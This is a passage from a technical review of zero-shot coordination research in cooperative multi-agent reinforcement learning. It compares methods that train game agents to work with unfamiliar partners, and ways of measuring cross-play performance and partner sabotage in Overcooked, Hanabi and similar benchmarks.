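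The last component, partner-play regularisation, has the base agent also play some games with the agents it will meet outside its manipulator's copy of the game. It receives the normal reward in these games, at a low weight. These games address the gap that the best-response constraint leaves in situations a partner never visits. In the lamp example, if the manipulator always turned the lamp on, Bob would get no training in how to respond to an unlit lamp. In a few games with an Alice who leaves it off, he scores 20 points less for naming the wrong animal than for naming the right one. Even a small weight favours the right answer, because nothing in his own objective rewards the wrong one.

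These games should also help with the other gap, where a partner behaves so badly that every reply is equally good. When the manipulator does this, only the partner-play games give the base agent a reason to prefer one reply. But their weight has to stay low, because too much partner-play removes the manipulator's influence. Lauffer and colleagues found that weights of 0.05 to 0.1 were better for producing varied agents, and 0.1 to 0.2 for robust ones.

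### Coins and a penalty square

To produce varied agents, the manipulators pursue the usual objective of cross-play minimisation. The base agents never receive this objective themselves.

Lauffer and colleagues tested this version in STORM, a grid world where two players collect red and green coins. When the players interact, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. Collecting only red and collecting only green are therefore two natural conventions. The RPG teams learned one each. When players from different teams were paired, they began with opposite colours, noticed the mismatch, and then picked up matching coins and earned part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents drove the cross-play score to zero.

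A score of zero could still come from agents rigidly following their own conventions, without any sabotage, so the researchers added a penalty square. Both players lost 0.1 for every step either spent in the top-left corner, which had no other use. CoMeDi's agents learned to collect large penalties in cross-play, while the RPG agents avoided the square with every partner. This is stronger evidence of sabotage than a low score alone, because entering the corner serves no colour convention. A higher mixed-play weight might have changed CoMeDi's behaviour, because the balance between its two weights determines whether training rewards sabotage.

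### How much variety does Cramped Room allow?

In the Cramped Room kitchen, CoMeDi's agents scored 220 in self-play but 2 in cross-play. Like the agents trained by plain cross-play minimisation, they blocked the plate dispenser. The RPG agents scored 240 in both tests. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little real variety, and that teams score badly together there only if training rewards sabotage.

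Their own attack on a fixed agent casts doubt on this. They used RPG to train a partner to score badly with an agent that scored 240 in self-play, and the pair scored 4.6. The fixed agent relied on both chefs moving around each other clockwise, but the new partner had learned to go counter-clockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Going counter-clockwise is reasonable with a partner that does the same, so this kitchen has at least two conventions that clash badly.

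If a counter-clockwise team can also score about 240 with itself, the population method missed a much better solution to its objective. With a cross-play weight of 0.25, two compatible teams score 240 − 0.25 × 240 = 180 on this objective, while two teams that move in opposite directions would score about 239. The manipulators may have failed to find the second direction, or partner-play may have taught both teams to cope with either direction. The result shows that a good team in this kitchen doesn't need to sabotage strangers, but it is weak evidence that the kitchen has no other good strategies.

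In one Overcooked kitchen, ordinary self-play left agents partly incompatible even though nothing in the training rewarded a low score. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 253 in self-play and 187 when agents from independent runs were paired. Unfamiliar situations could explain part of the difference, as they do in other Overcooked kitchens.

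### Attacks on trained agents

In a broader test, Lauffer and colleagues hid each player's position from its partner in STORM, so that a victim could not adapt by watching its partner. They attacked agents from seven training methods with three attackers. The first minimised the victim's score. The second did the same under RPG. The third, also under RPG, maximised regret, meaning it looked for a way of playing that another agent could handle well but the victim could not.

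| Victim's training | Score in training | Unconstrained attack | RPG attack on score | RPG attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret training with RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Cross-play minimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
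| Cross-play minimisation with RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The unconstrained attacker collected no coins, so every victim scored zero and the attack revealed nothing about their weaknesses. The zeros for ordinary adversarial training show the learning failure described earlier, since the victim had practised only with a partner that did not cooperate.

RPG made the victims much more robust when it was used to find weaknesses during training, but it gave little protection when it was used for cross-play minimisation. Cross-play minimisation with RPG scored 0.25 under the regret attack, barely better than self-play's 0.16. Training a population to contain different conventions doesn't ensure that each member can handle a convention other than its own.

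The table also shows that a high score under attack can mean that the attack failed. Both RPG attackers choose from the same rational policies, so a perfect attack on the score would never leave a victim with a higher score than the regret attack does. But the attack on the score left the last victim with 0.96, even though there was a partner that reduced the victim's score to 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that this attack finds weaknesses inconsistently. The manipulators in Cramped Room could have missed a second convention in the same way.

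In Overcooked, the RPG populations played better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents did. In Forced Coordination, the RPG agent that received onions scored almost perfectly with partners from every training method, whereas self-play agents trained with low and high entropy were completely incompatible with each other. RPG also scored well above self-play in cross-play on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where strong entropy regularisation had not been enough.

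### The cost of differentiating through learning

Training with cross-play minimisation took about twice as long as training without it, because it doubled the number of agents. Adding manipulators slowed training by another factor of three. This overhead grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents in training. Estimates of the higher-order gradients also vary widely between samples, so the experiments needed large batches of games.

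Lauffer and colleagues used a simple actor-critic algorithm instead of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) because PPO limits the size of each update, which might interfere with these gradients. They have no proof that training reaches policies that satisfy the best-response constraint. During training, a base agent is only moving towards a best response, and its manipulator is changing too.

### Regret and competent teammates

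Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, avoids higher-order gradients by rewarding a difficult teammate for causing regret. Regret is the gap between the best score any partner could earn with the teammate and the score the learner earns. A chef who never moves in Forced Coordination causes no regret, because no other partner could do better with that chef than the learner does.

Maximising regret alone can still select a bad teammate. In one example, a teammate who plays X earns 5 with any learner, while one who plays Y earns 1 if the learner plays A and 0 if it plays B. X never causes regret. If the learner plays A with probability p, Y causes regret of 1 − p, so maximising regret selects Y, even though every learner scores lower with Y than with X. Adding the best achievable score to the objective, with weight λ, gives totals of 5λ for X and 1 − p + λ for Y. The total is then higher for X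 with every learner if λ is above 0.25.

This addition ensures competence only from the start of the game, so a teammate could still ruin situations that its own best partner never reaches. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from situations throughout the game. Let V_B(s) be the score from situation s onwards if the teammate plays with its best response, and V_L(s) the score if it plays with the learner. Collecting the terms of the objective gives

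E_XP[(1 + λ₁)V_B(s) − V_L(s)] + E_SP[(1 + λ₂)V_B(s) − V_L(s)]

The first average covers situations that the teammate reaches with the learner, and the second covers those it reaches with its best response. Suppose a bad move in a situation from the first average lowers the score by h points with either partner. The move lowers the V_B term by (1 + λ₁)h, but the learner's loss adds h back, so the objective falls by λ₁h. Training therefore no longer rewards this kind of sabotage if λ₁ is positive.

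The program collects the data by saving situations from games with one partner and restarting from them with the other, or by switching partners partway through a game, as mixed-play does. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, a new teammate and its best response learn from scratch while the learner stays fixed. In the second, the learner practises with teammates drawn evenly from all those produced so far. Keeping the old teammates prevents the learner from forgetting earlier conventions as it learns new ones.

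In the five-step sabotage game, ROTATE's teammates almost never chose the action that ended the game. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights, λ₁ = 3 was enough to eliminate that action even with λ₂ = 0. When they required competence only from the start, teammates still sabotaged with an average probability of 0.21 at the largest weight they tried, 5.

A move can still raise ROTATE's objective if it harms the learner much more than it harms the best partner. In the earlier game where player Y can choose D instead of C, D lowers the payoff by 0.1 with a partner who plays A and by 1 with a partner who plays B. If the learner plays B, D scores higher than C under that objective unless λ₁ + λ₂ exceeds 18. RPG excludes D because C is better against every partner, but D may be acceptable by Wang and colleagues' standard, since some partner could still earn 0.9 with it.

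### How well ROTATE works

Wang and colleagues tested learners with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates per task, including self-play agents and hand-written programs. The tasks were the five original Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must cooperate to collect apples. The table compares ROTATE with CoMeDi and with a learner trained against an adversary that simply minimised its reward. The foraging scores are percentages of the apples collected.

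| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Reward-minimising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 |

ROTATE did best in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef can prepare and serve soup alone. In that task, training with a hostile partner teaches the learner to be self-sufficient, which works well with any partner. Training with hostile partners performed very badly in the two tasks where a chef or forager most needs help.

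CoMeDi came close in several tasks, and its small deficits in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination may be due to chance. Its usefulness here is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that sabotaging partners ruin a learner's training. When paired with models that imitate human players, ROTATE had the highest average in only two of the five kitchens, but it was more consistent. Its lowest score was 0.61 of what the human model achieved with a copy of itself, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi.

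How cooperative the teammates should be depended on the task. In Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, the learner scored highest with new partners when the competence weight was intermediate. Higher weights worked better in the other three tasks.

Wang and colleagues looked for handshakes by replacing a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. They expected the score to drop suddenly if the teammate had a handshake. In Counter Circuit, the average score fell smoothly, from 140.6 with no random actions to 140.4 at 10 per cent, 102.3 at 50 per cent and 16.3 at 100 per cent.

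The small loss at 10 per cent is more informative than the smooth curve, because handshakes could also produce a smooth decline. If every teammate required one particular action at the start and earned nothing without it, a random choice among six actions would break the handshake in about 8 per cent of games and lower the average to about 129. The small loss therefore makes widespread one-step handshakes unlikely, but a single saboteur might barely change the average, and a password that agents can repeat would survive some random actions.

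The researchers also watched recordings of representative teams in Counter Circuit and saw six conventions, such as passing onions across the counter or carrying them around it, but no blocking or hoarding. In Level-Based Foraging, 2 of the 30 teammates did nothing and scored zero with everyone. ROTATE's theorem guarantees an average level of competence for teammates that fully maximise the objective, but training doesn't always produce them.

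### Adversaries limited to plausible partners

A designer can also limit the adversary to partners that resemble real players. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) does this with a method called GOAT. The method first trains a generative model to reproduce the behaviour of cooperative agents in recorded games. The model turns a list of 16 numbers, called a latent vector, into a complete policy, and changing the vector changes the style of play.

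The researchers then freeze the model. An adversary chooses latent vectors, and the learner practises with the resulting partners. The adversary earns the difference between a partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the learner:

regret = J(P, P) − J(P, L)

Here P is the partner and L is the learner. The adversary can select a partner from the model but cannot train that partner to recognise or harm the learner.

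Freezing the model alone was not enough. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for a low score with the learner, it mostly chose vectors from one small region, including one that produced a partner that stood still in a corner. Such a partner also scores badly with a copy of itself, so it causes little regret. When they rewarded the adversary for regret instead, it moved through several regions as the learner adapted, and the learner did better with a held-out model of human play.

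In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than GAMMA, the previous best method, in a kitchen where players can cook with onions or tomatoes. GAMMA uses the same kind of generative model but samples its partners at random, so the comparison mainly shows the value of GOAT's search. The two methods did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit, which the researchers attribute to scores close to the maximum. One of their other p-values is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, far smaller than scores from 40 people would normally produce, so the tests may have treated many observations from the same person as independent.

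Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a model trained on recordings of cooperative games cannot produce saboteurs, but this depends on how the recorded agents played. For a small matrix game, they trained the model on CoMeDi agents, and CoMeDi has produced saboteurs elsewhere. If the recordings contained handshakes, the model could learn to reproduce them. Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that with too little data the model may memorise a few examples, which would leave the adversary little to search.

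Using each partner's score with its own copy as the benchmark also excludes some useful partners. A chef who only fetches plates scores zero with another chef who does the same, but could work well with someone who cooks. GOAT's adversary gains nothing by presenting this partner, whereas ROTATE could still select it because it compares the learner with the partner's best response.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

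RPG, ROTATE and GOAT all reward some part of the system for the learner's failures, so they need a safeguard against sabotage. Other methods avoid this incentive by training every agent for a high score and creating variety through changes to the task.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) trains a single agent by ordinary self-play in a constantly changing set of environments. In one small example, two agents earn reward by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, one team may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another learns the reverse. When starting positions and squares change in every game, "red goes up" stops being useful, and the agents need a rule that depends on the situation, such as going to the square the partner is not approaching.

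In this game, agents trained in varied environments earned 0.931 of the maximum in cross-play on a layout they had never seen. A partner that responded perfectly to both conventions would earn 0.955. Agents trained with a varied population in a single layout adapted to new partners there but failed when the squares moved.

For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and excluded the five original ones from training. Agents trained in the generated kitchens still had a higher average cross-play score in the original five than agents trained in those five. Two of the rival methods scored zero in all 100 newly generated test kitchens. Training the generator-trained agents for another 100 million steps in one original kitchen improved their cross-play there but made them worse in new kitchens.

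High cross-play scores could mean that every run had learned the same habit, such as always moving clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with agents trained by other methods, and an analysis of these scores still favoured training across environments. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues with the clockwise chef, they did not use an adversary to search for a partner that would defeat their agents.

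When paired with 80 human players in two familiar kitchens, agents trained across environments scored lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those same kitchens with a self-play partner whose actions were partly random. But people rated the agents trained across environments more highly as partners and bumped into them less often. The researchers suggest that agents that make way for a human player may lose points when the human plays badly.

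### Blocking parts of the task

State blocking, the method of Kang and colleagues, produces variety within a single environment. It gives a partner a penalty for approaching a chosen state, so the partner has to find another way to do the task. The reward is

r̃ₜ = rₜ − α Σ 1 / (‖sₜ₊₁ − s̃‖ + ε)

where rₜ is the normal reward, the sum runs over the blocked states s̃, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state, and α sets its strength. The learner receives only the normal reward. It practises half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners.

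Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a chef picks up a plate, could make a partner useless, so the program estimates how much blocking each state lowers the partner's expected score and gradually blocks the most damaging ones less often. The partner may become less competent, but it never gains from the learner's failure and has no reason to use a handshake.

The clearest result comes from a game where four agents have to reach four different destinations. Ordinary self-play scored 990 with familiar partners and 77 with unfamiliar ones, while state blocking scored 982 and 957. The next-best method with unfamiliar partners, which trains with partners from different runs and stages of learning, scored 236.

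Kang and colleagues also compared the methods in Overcooked. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the inter-seed cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Cross-environment training | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
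| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |

State blocking used 30 million training steps, compared with 3 billion for cross-environment training. But it trained in the test kitchens, which Jha and colleagues' original procedure excludes from training, so the table does not show which method would work better in a new kitchen. In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked partners lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 38, so these partners account for most of the gain. State blocking also scored highest in all five original kitchens in a study with 40 people.

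### Varied partners and adaptation

More variety in training does not guarantee that an agent will adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) shows this with a 16-round signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number or bails out. Bob learns the correct number after each round, so he could work out an unfamiliar Alice's code as they play.

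A single Bob trained with a small pool of Alices learned to adapt to each of them reasonably well. As the pool grew, Bob's policy became more fixed, doing passably with many partners but adapting poorly to any one of them. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning many codes and remembering enough to tell them apart. They grouped similar partners, trained a specialist for each group, and used a model of the partner's intentions to choose between the specialists during play. This did better than a single agent, and its advantage grew with the size of the pool.

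## How coordination and sabotage are measured

Researchers studying zero-shot coordination usually report a cross-play matrix. They train several teams with the same method but different random seeds, then pair a player from each team with a player from every other team. Row i, column j gives the average score when the first player comes from team i and the second from team j. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, and the other cells contain the cross-play scores.

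Suppose four self-play teams have learned the cat-and-dog game. Teams 1 and 2 use one lamp code, and teams 3 and 4 use the opposite code.

| | Bob 1 | Bob 2 | Bob 3 | Bob 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alice 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alice 3 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alice 4 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 10 and the cross-play scores elsewhere average −3.3, a gap of 13.3 points. Averaging all 16 cells would give 0 and make the runs look more compatible than they are. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) leaves the diagonal out of its cross-play scores.

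Their matrices for this game look like a checkerboard because runs with different codes are in no particular order. Sorting the runs by code produces solid blocks like those above, which show how many conventions the runs have learned. The average score doesn't show this, because it is the same whether every pair scores 12 or half the pairs score 24 and the other half score 0. Gessler and colleagues measured an average cross-play score of 59 for ordinary self-play agents in the original Counter Circuit kitchen, but some pairs scored as well as trained teams and others failed completely.

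A large number of games can make these averages look more certain than they are. Lucas and Allen played 2,500 games with each pair, almost 41 million in total, and report standard errors of about 0.01 points. These errors reflect random variation in the cards dealt but not variation between training runs, and one method had only five trained agents. Chirra and colleagues estimate the error in their cross-play averages by leaving out one training run at a time.

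A small gap can also be misleading, because a method can score poorly in both self-play and cross-play. Fictitious co-play trains an agent as a best response to a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions. In OvercookedV2's simple Grounded Coordination layout, its agents scored 64 in self-play and 46 in cross-play. That 18-point gap is far smaller than the 210 points for ordinary self-play, but agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 154 with their own partners.

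### Diagnosing a score of 1

Suppose two Hanabi agents each average 24 points in self-play but only 1 point together. There are at least four possible explanations:

- They use opposite codes. One gives a colour hint to mean "play this card", and the other takes it to mean "discard this card".
- They are brittle. Each leads the other into positions it has never practised, where its choices are close to arbitrary.
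- Their strategies do not fit together, although neither misreads a hint. For example, one agent plays a card only after two hints about it, and its partner never gives a second.
- At least one of them is a saboteur.

The way the games end rules out some of these possibilities. An average of 1 could come from one game that scored 24 and 23 games in which the pair lost all its lives and scored zero. It could also come from games in which the pair kept its lives but played only one card successfully before the deck ran out, which would suggest that the partners' strategies are incompatible.

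If the pair is losing its lives, the tester can count plays the agent could tell were bad, as Cui and colleagues did. An agent with an opposite code makes few such plays, because it believes its plays are good. However, a brittle agent can make them by mistake, and a saboteur can avoid them by playing cards it has no hints about.

Recording which agent loses each life also helps distinguish sabotage from mismatched codes. Two honest agents with opposite codes should both lose some lives, whereas a single saboteur loses most of them. Two saboteurs might share the losses, so the tester should also pair each agent with a partner known to be honest.

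Scores with third partners show how widely an agent fails to coordinate. An agent with a common convention scores well with any partner that shares it, while a saboteur usually scores badly with all partners from outside its own training run. An honest agent with a rare convention may score just as badly, which is why one ADVERSITY agent was hard to distinguish from a saboteur by its scores.

A conditional action table records how often an agent gives each reply to each of its partner's moves. An agent with an opposite code replies to a colour hint the same way no matter who gives it. A brittle agent's replies become erratic with strangers, and a saboteur's replies change after a failed handshake. The tester has to compare similar positions, because a sensible reply also depends on the cards.

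Replays can separate the last two cases. The tester saves a position just before the agent starts losing lives and resumes play from there with the agent's own training partner. An honest agent with an opposite code should recover once it receives familiar signals. A brittle agent may keep playing badly because the position is still unfamiliar, and a saboteur may do the same because its history still contains a failed handshake. If changing only the suspected password in that history stops the bad play, sabotage is the likely explanation. To test for opposite codes, the tester can translate one agent's signals into the other's code. In the cat-and-dog game, reversing the lamp signal would raise a mismatched pair's score from −10 to 10.

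| Explanation | Plays known to be bad | Lives lost | Replies to the same signal | Replay with own partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite codes | Few | By both players | Same with everyone | Recovers |
| Brittleness | Some | By either player | Erratic with strangers | May still fail |
| Strategies that do not fit | Few | Few | Same with everyone | Recovers |
| Sabotage after a handshake | Often many | Mostly by the saboteur | Change after the handshake fails | Fails until the password is restored |

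An agent that sabotages without recognising its partner, like the player who chose D in the earlier matrix game, would respond to every partner in the same way. So the tester would have to check whether the agent's actions are bad for the team.

### Testing for brittleness by retraining

Brittle agents can look like saboteurs. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had made available online and found that leaving plates on several counters in Cramped Room was enough to disrupt their behavior. The agents stood still in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down an onion, although their training had rewarded them for delivering soup.

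To measure how much of the gap came from such unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues paired ten agents in every combination and saved every tenth state of their games. Each agent then trained in self-play from these saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. Agents from different runs could not agree on conventions because they never trained together, but they did practise situations that arise with unfamiliar partners. Each cell in the table below gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

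| Original kitchen | Ordinary training | Training from saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores more than doubled but remained 71 points below self-play scores, partly because self-play improved too. The gap alone would therefore understate how much the extra practice helped.

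The gap also depends on the details of training. In Cramped Room it was 2 points here, but Kang and colleagues measured a gap of 66 points for ordinary self-play in the same kitchen.

### Agreement between runs of one method

Researchers still compare methods mainly by inter-seed cross-play. Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. If agents trained by the same method cannot work together, there is little reason to expect them to work with strangers. But agents may score well together only because the method leads every run to the same conventions. In an extreme case, a training program that ignored its random seed would produce the same policy every time, and its cross-play score would equal its self-play score even if that policy sabotaged all other partners.

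Chirra and colleagues tested this in 2026 by pairing trained two-player Hanabi agents with two kinds of outside partner. The first was two bots trained on human games, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). The second was Will-Hanabi, a program from the Hanabi community that follows the first level of the H-group conventions, a written set of rules popular with online players.

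| Training | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The human-trained bots average 23.80 with themselves, and Will-Hanabi averages 21.05. Higher entropy raised agreement between runs by almost nine points but did not clearly improve scores with either outside partner. With the human-trained bots, the high-entropy agents scored two points lower than ordinary IPPO, but this difference could be chance because the standard error for ordinary IPPO is 1.54.

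The two off-belief versions score about equally well with their own kind, but their scores with the human-trained bots differ by almost five points. Level 4 comes from Hu and colleagues' original work, and level 6 from Forkel and colleagues' version based on IPPO. Because the versions differ in both level and learning algorithm, it is unclear from the scores which of these matters. In the original tests, scores with Clone Bot rose slightly with each level up to the fourth, so the higher level is not an obvious cause of the difference.

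All four methods did badly with Will-Hanabi. Under its conventions, a hint about 2s that includes a player's oldest unhinted card can mean "keep that card", which the player would otherwise discard next. A partner who takes the hint as an instruction to play may lose a life.

The human-trained bots also learned from players who use H-group conventions, yet level 4 scored more than 14 points higher with them than with Will-Hanabi. The bots may cope better with unfamiliar play. Their networks use the whole game history, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to adjust when a partner's moves suggest a different convention. A high score with a test bot can therefore reflect the bot's flexibility as well as the agent's.

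### Partners trained by other algorithms

Lucas and Allen proposed testing each method with agents trained by other algorithms, which they call inter-algorithm cross-play. For an algorithm α and a pool of other algorithms β, the score is

J_inter(α) = E_π∼α, ρ∼β [J_XP(π, ρ)]

One study tested 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms. The last column below gives scores with partners from three self-play methods not designed for zero-shot coordination.

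| Training | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Self-play methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same with other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Adding other-play improved agreement between agents trained with the same method by more than four points, but made no difference when they were paired with agents trained with other algorithms. Agents trained with off-belief learning had the best agreement with each other but the worst score with agents trained with other algorithms.

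Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, did best when paired with agents trained by the other algorithms. During training, one player receives a secret random number and changes its style of play to match. The other player tries to infer the number, and both earn a bonus when its guess is good. Only the player that learned to guess takes part in the final tests. In the cat-and-dog game, Any-Play achieved the best possible cross-play score when the secret number had four possible values, which is also how many actions Alice has. With two, three, five or six possible values, some pairs failed, so the result depended on choosing the right number of values.

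The ranking also depends on the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 were trained with SAD, and Any-Play was also built on SAD. The pool had no agents closely related to off-belief learning. Lucas and Allen reply that SAD was probably a handicap, since plain SAD did badly even among so many related agents. But the ranking reversed with human-trained bots, where level-4 off-belief agents scored higher than the other baselines. A low score with a pool of algorithms therefore does not mean that an agent will do badly with humanlike partners.

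### Learning from repeated games

An agent that starts badly with a stranger might improve if it can keep learning. In a test by Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Hanabi agents updated their networks while playing repeatedly with a fixed partner. The researchers define adaptation regret over T games as

R_T(i, j) = T C*ⱼ − E[Σₜ Cᵢⱼᵗ]

Here Cᵢⱼᵗ is learner i's score with partner j in game t, and C*ⱼ is the best score possible with that partner. Nekoei and colleagues set C*ⱼ to 25, the maximum score in Hanabi, for every partner. Lower regret is better, but very different learners can have the same regret. Over 100 games, a learner that always scores 15 has a regret of 1,000, and so does one that scores 5 in the first 50 games and 25 in the rest. The researchers therefore also report scores at several stages.

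All the methods needed millions of games to adapt well. Off-belief agents eventually reached the highest scores. But with the most varied partners, agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simple self-play method, started from about the same score and were ahead after 20,000 games. Even with careful tuning, every method needed at least thousands of games to adapt well to a group of partners, far more than most people would play with one partner.

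To choose varied partners, Nekoei and colleagues measured diversity from the cross-play matrix:

D = 1 − (average cross-play score) / 25

Each partner also had to play well with at least one other agent. Saboteurs can meet both conditions. A group that averages 24 in self-play and 0 in cross-play has the maximum diversity of 1, whether its members follow incompatible conventions in good faith or ruin games on purpose.

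### What the benchmarks isolate

OvercookedV2 tests three abilities in separate layouts: giving up 5 points to reveal the recipe (Grounded Coordination), agreeing on signals during play (Test-Time Protocol Formation), and learning from a partner's cooking (Demo Cook).

Some brittleness remains in these layouts. In the simple Demo Cook layout, training from saved states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with 47 for other-play. Agents there apparently needed more practice as well as better ways of interpreting each other's actions. In the Grounded Coordination Ring layout, the same training left the score slightly below zero.

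The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge tests whether agents can play Hanabi with partners that resemble people. Its designers first trained bots to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. These bots often failed in situations missing from the recordings, and in three-player games they lost all their lives about 71 per cent of the time. The designers then improved them through self-play with the loss

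L = (1 − λ)L_IPPO + λ D_KL(π_BC ‖ π)

L_IPPO is the usual self-play loss, π_BC is the imitation policy, and D_KL increases as the new policy π moves away from π_BC. After this training, the three-player bots scored zero in only about 0.3 per cent of games. The two-player bots still predicted the exact human move 63 per cent of the time, which was 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the imitation bots did.

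The bots also gave hints about as often as people did and had similar amounts of information about the cards they played. These averages are weak evidence that the bots followed human conventions, since players with very different conventions could produce the same averages. The bots' ability to play with the imitation bots is better evidence, although those games tended either to go very well or to fail completely.

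The organisers keep the bots on their own server so entrants cannot train against them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets 1,000 games. The organisers have released 3,079 human games for training. The table gives the mean score followed by the median.

| Training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 / 22 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
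| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Imitation followed by self-play | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |

In two-player games, other-play has a median score of 19 but a mean below 14, because many games go well and some fail completely. The highest three-player score, 14.62, came from the language model DeepSeek-R1, but it played only 100 games.

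Imitation alone predicted human moves best but scored lowest, so predicting people's moves well does not mean playing well with them. With the full collection of human games instead of the small public set, the best response to an imitation policy scored 22.59 in two-player games, which shows that the lack of human data had greatly limited that method.

Off-belief learning scored 21.04 in this test and 19.70 in Chirra and colleagues' retest. The bots' self-play score also differed, at 22.76 in this test and 23.80 in the retest, so the test conditions may have differed. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the bots directly with people.

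The third benchmark, Yokai, is a cooperative card game about memory and shared beliefs. Players take turns looking at hidden cards and moving them to group them by colour (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025, *The Yōkai Learning Environment*). In an expanded version of the paper, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) argue that Hanabi has become less useful for comparing methods because inter-seed cross-play is now almost perfect. Chirra and colleagues reprint the Yokai scores for the easiest setting, with nine cards and perfect memory of what each player has seen.

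| Training | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Other-play ranks above off-belief learning here, although the order was reversed in Hanabi. The gap between self-play and cross-play is almost the same for both methods, at 1.8 and 1.7 points, so off-belief learning ranks lower mainly because its agents play worse even with the partners they trained with, not because their conventions are less compatible.

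Without perfect memory, other-play scored 0.0 even in self-play, or 0.3 with a network better suited to long histories. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in this harder setting over 25 games, a small sample but enough to show that the task is possible.

### Tests with people

A score also does not always show whether people want to play with an agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program. Twenty-nine people each played a practice game, then three games with each agent. They did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order. Participants answered questions after every game and compared the agents at the end.

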